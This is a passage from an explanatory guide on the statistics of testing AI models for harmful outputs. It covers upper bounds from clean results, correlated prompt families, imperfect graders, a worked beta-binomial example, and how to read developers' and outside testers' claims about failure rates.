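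Larger graders may do better, but a tester has to measure the accuracy of the one they used. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by an international network of government AI bodies, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. For rare failures, the tester also needs a set of known failures, as described earlier. The guidance doesn't cover adversarial testing or how to interpret results, so it helps little with wording a clean result.

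The EQUATOR Network's *23b. Reasons for stopping recruitment* advises medical researchers to report why a trial ended early, who made the decision and what part the funder played. It cites a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. Of these, 28 did not report the planned sample size and 48 did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision.

Stopping a trial early for reasons unrelated to its results, such as a loss of funding, is unlikely to bias it. In one of the network's examples, researchers stopped a vaccine trial because supply problems had forced a nationwide change of vaccine. A tester whose model is replaced halfway through is in much the same position and can report the bound for the trials completed on the old version.

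Stopping early for lack of money or time is equally harmless if the tester reports the number of trials actually completed. After an account suspension, the tester should report whether the last response arrived and what it contained. The tester should also disclose any earlier runs they abandoned after a failure.

### One case from end to end

In the invented test, 50,000 clean responses came from 2,000 families of 25 prompts each. If all the responses were independent and the grader were perfect, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 16,700, but correcting for these two assumptions raises it.

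| Assumption | Trials that count | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses, perfect grader | 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within families | 14,700 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Grader also misses 20 percent of failures | 11,800 | 1 in 3,900 |

The correlation gives a design effect of 3.4, which leaves about 14,700 effective trials. Allowing for the missed failures multiplies the bound by 1.25, to roughly 1 in 3,900.

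This is a first approximation, because the exact formula is meant for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur's template therefore has one field for the exact bound on all 50,000 trials and another for a bound that models the clustering directly. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards institute, also argues for explicit statistical models, because common methods can rest on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty.

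The proper model here is the beta-binomial, with each family's failure probability drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a correlation of 0.1 means that *a* + *b* = 9, and the average failure rate is *a*/9. When *a* is small, the chance that a family of 25 has no failures is about

1 − *a*(1/9 + 1/10 + … + 1/33) = 1 − 1.37*a*

The probability that all 2,000 families are clean is (1 − 1.37*a*)²⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives *a* = 0.00109 and an upper bound of about 1 in 8,200. If the grader misses a fifth of failures at random, the bound is about 1 in 7,250. If it misses the same share, but whole families at a time, perhaps because they share a code word, the bound is about 1 in 6,600.

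The rough figure of 1 in 3,900 is therefore more cautious. In the beta-binomial model, a family with any failures has about two on average, so clustering roughly halves the evidence. The design effect gives a larger reduction because it puts extra weight on families with many failures.

The correlation and the share of failures the grader catches can matter more than the choice of model. By the rough method, a correlation of 0.3 would weaken the bound to about 1 in 1,600. With the original correlation, the bound would be about 1 in 2,400 if the grader caught 48 percent of failures and about 1 in 290 if it caught 6 percent. Even the 80 percent catch rate is uncertain, since a grader that caught 80 of 100 known failures might catch only 72 percent in the long run.

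A fair summary of the test would be that, with 95 percent confidence, this version of the model gives working instructions in fewer than about one in 3,900 responses to prompts like these, assuming the correlation is at most 0.1 and the grader catches at least 80 percent of failures.

### How to read four common statements

The statement "No harmful outputs were observed" puts no limit on the failure rate unless the number of trials is also given. With 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, it supports an upper bound of one in 174. Kaur argues that developers should publish this bound instead of the bare statement.

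The number of responses per prompt matters too. When Broadwater took three responses to each prompt, 81.7 percent of the prompt-model pairs showed no failures, even though the models' average failure rates ranged from about 7 to 32 percent. Three clean responses to a prompt rule out only a failure probability above 63 percent for that prompt.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) words its result more carefully. In a test of an automated evaluation system, none of 20 components produced a false result, and the paper reports an upper limit of 13.9 percent for components sampled in the same way. Splitting the data more finely gave 54 clean results and a limit of 5.4 percent, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive and bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

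A reported failure rate of "less than 0.1 percent" may be an observed rate or an upper bound. Four failures in 5,000 independent responses give an observed rate of 0.08 percent but an upper bound of 0.18 percent. Zero failures in 200 responses also give an observed rate below 0.1 percent, but the upper bound is 1.5 percent. The reported figure rules out a failure rate of one in 1,000 only if it is an upper bound, and establishing that bound takes at least 2,995 independent trials.

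Readers should also check whether the percentage counts responses, prompts or whole attack campaigns, and whether it is low enough for the harm in question.

A developer might respond to an outsider's report of a harmful response by saying, "We could not reproduce the failure." If the developer sent the prompt 20 times, the result only rules out a failure probability above about 14 percent. A prompt that fails on average once in 1,000 tries would pass 100 attempts in a row about 90 percent of the time, so the outsider's report could easily be true. Ruling out a probability that low would take about 3,000 clean attempts.

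The developer may also have tested a different system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, but most of the reporting systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. A failure seen in an app may not occur through the API, and the developer may have already fixed a failure that no longer appears. The developer's statement is useful only if it gives the number of attempts and the exact system tested.

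If an outside group reports one failure, kept a full record and had a person confirm that the response was harmful, the result shows that the system can fail, but not how often. One failure in 50,000 independent random trials gives a two-sided 95 percent interval for the failure rate of about one in 2 million to one in 9,000. That range doesn't apply if the group searched for a weakness and stopped when it found one.

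### What one reproduced failure shows

A failure that can be reproduced is much less likely to have been a recording error or a one-off glitch. Rerunning the prompt also gives a rough estimate of its elicitation probability. If the failure appears in 3 of 10 new attempts, that probability is probably between 7 and 65 percent.

The failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people send prompts like the one that produced the failure. If the elicitation probability is 30 percent and one request in 10 million is such a prompt, these prompts add only three failures per 100 million responses. A developer could run a million random trials without seeing one of these failures, and both the developer's clean result and the outsider's report of a failure would be correct.

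Kaur separates whether a model can ever produce a harmful output from how often it does. If a test procedure wrongly reports a reproduced failure 5 percent of the time, such a report favours the view that the model can fail by about 20 to 1. A clean test, however large, barely changes the odds that the model can fail, because a model that fails extremely rarely would probably pass too. Kaur notes that comparing the two kinds of evidence directly can make a single failure look eighteen times as strong as a clean test, and calls the comparison invalid because they bear on different questions.

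An outside group that reports a failure should publish how it chose its prompts and how many attempts it made, including those that did not produce the failure. The developer may have reason to act as soon as somebody reproduces a failure that gives working weapon instructions, but before acting on a rude reply it would want to know how often the model gives one.
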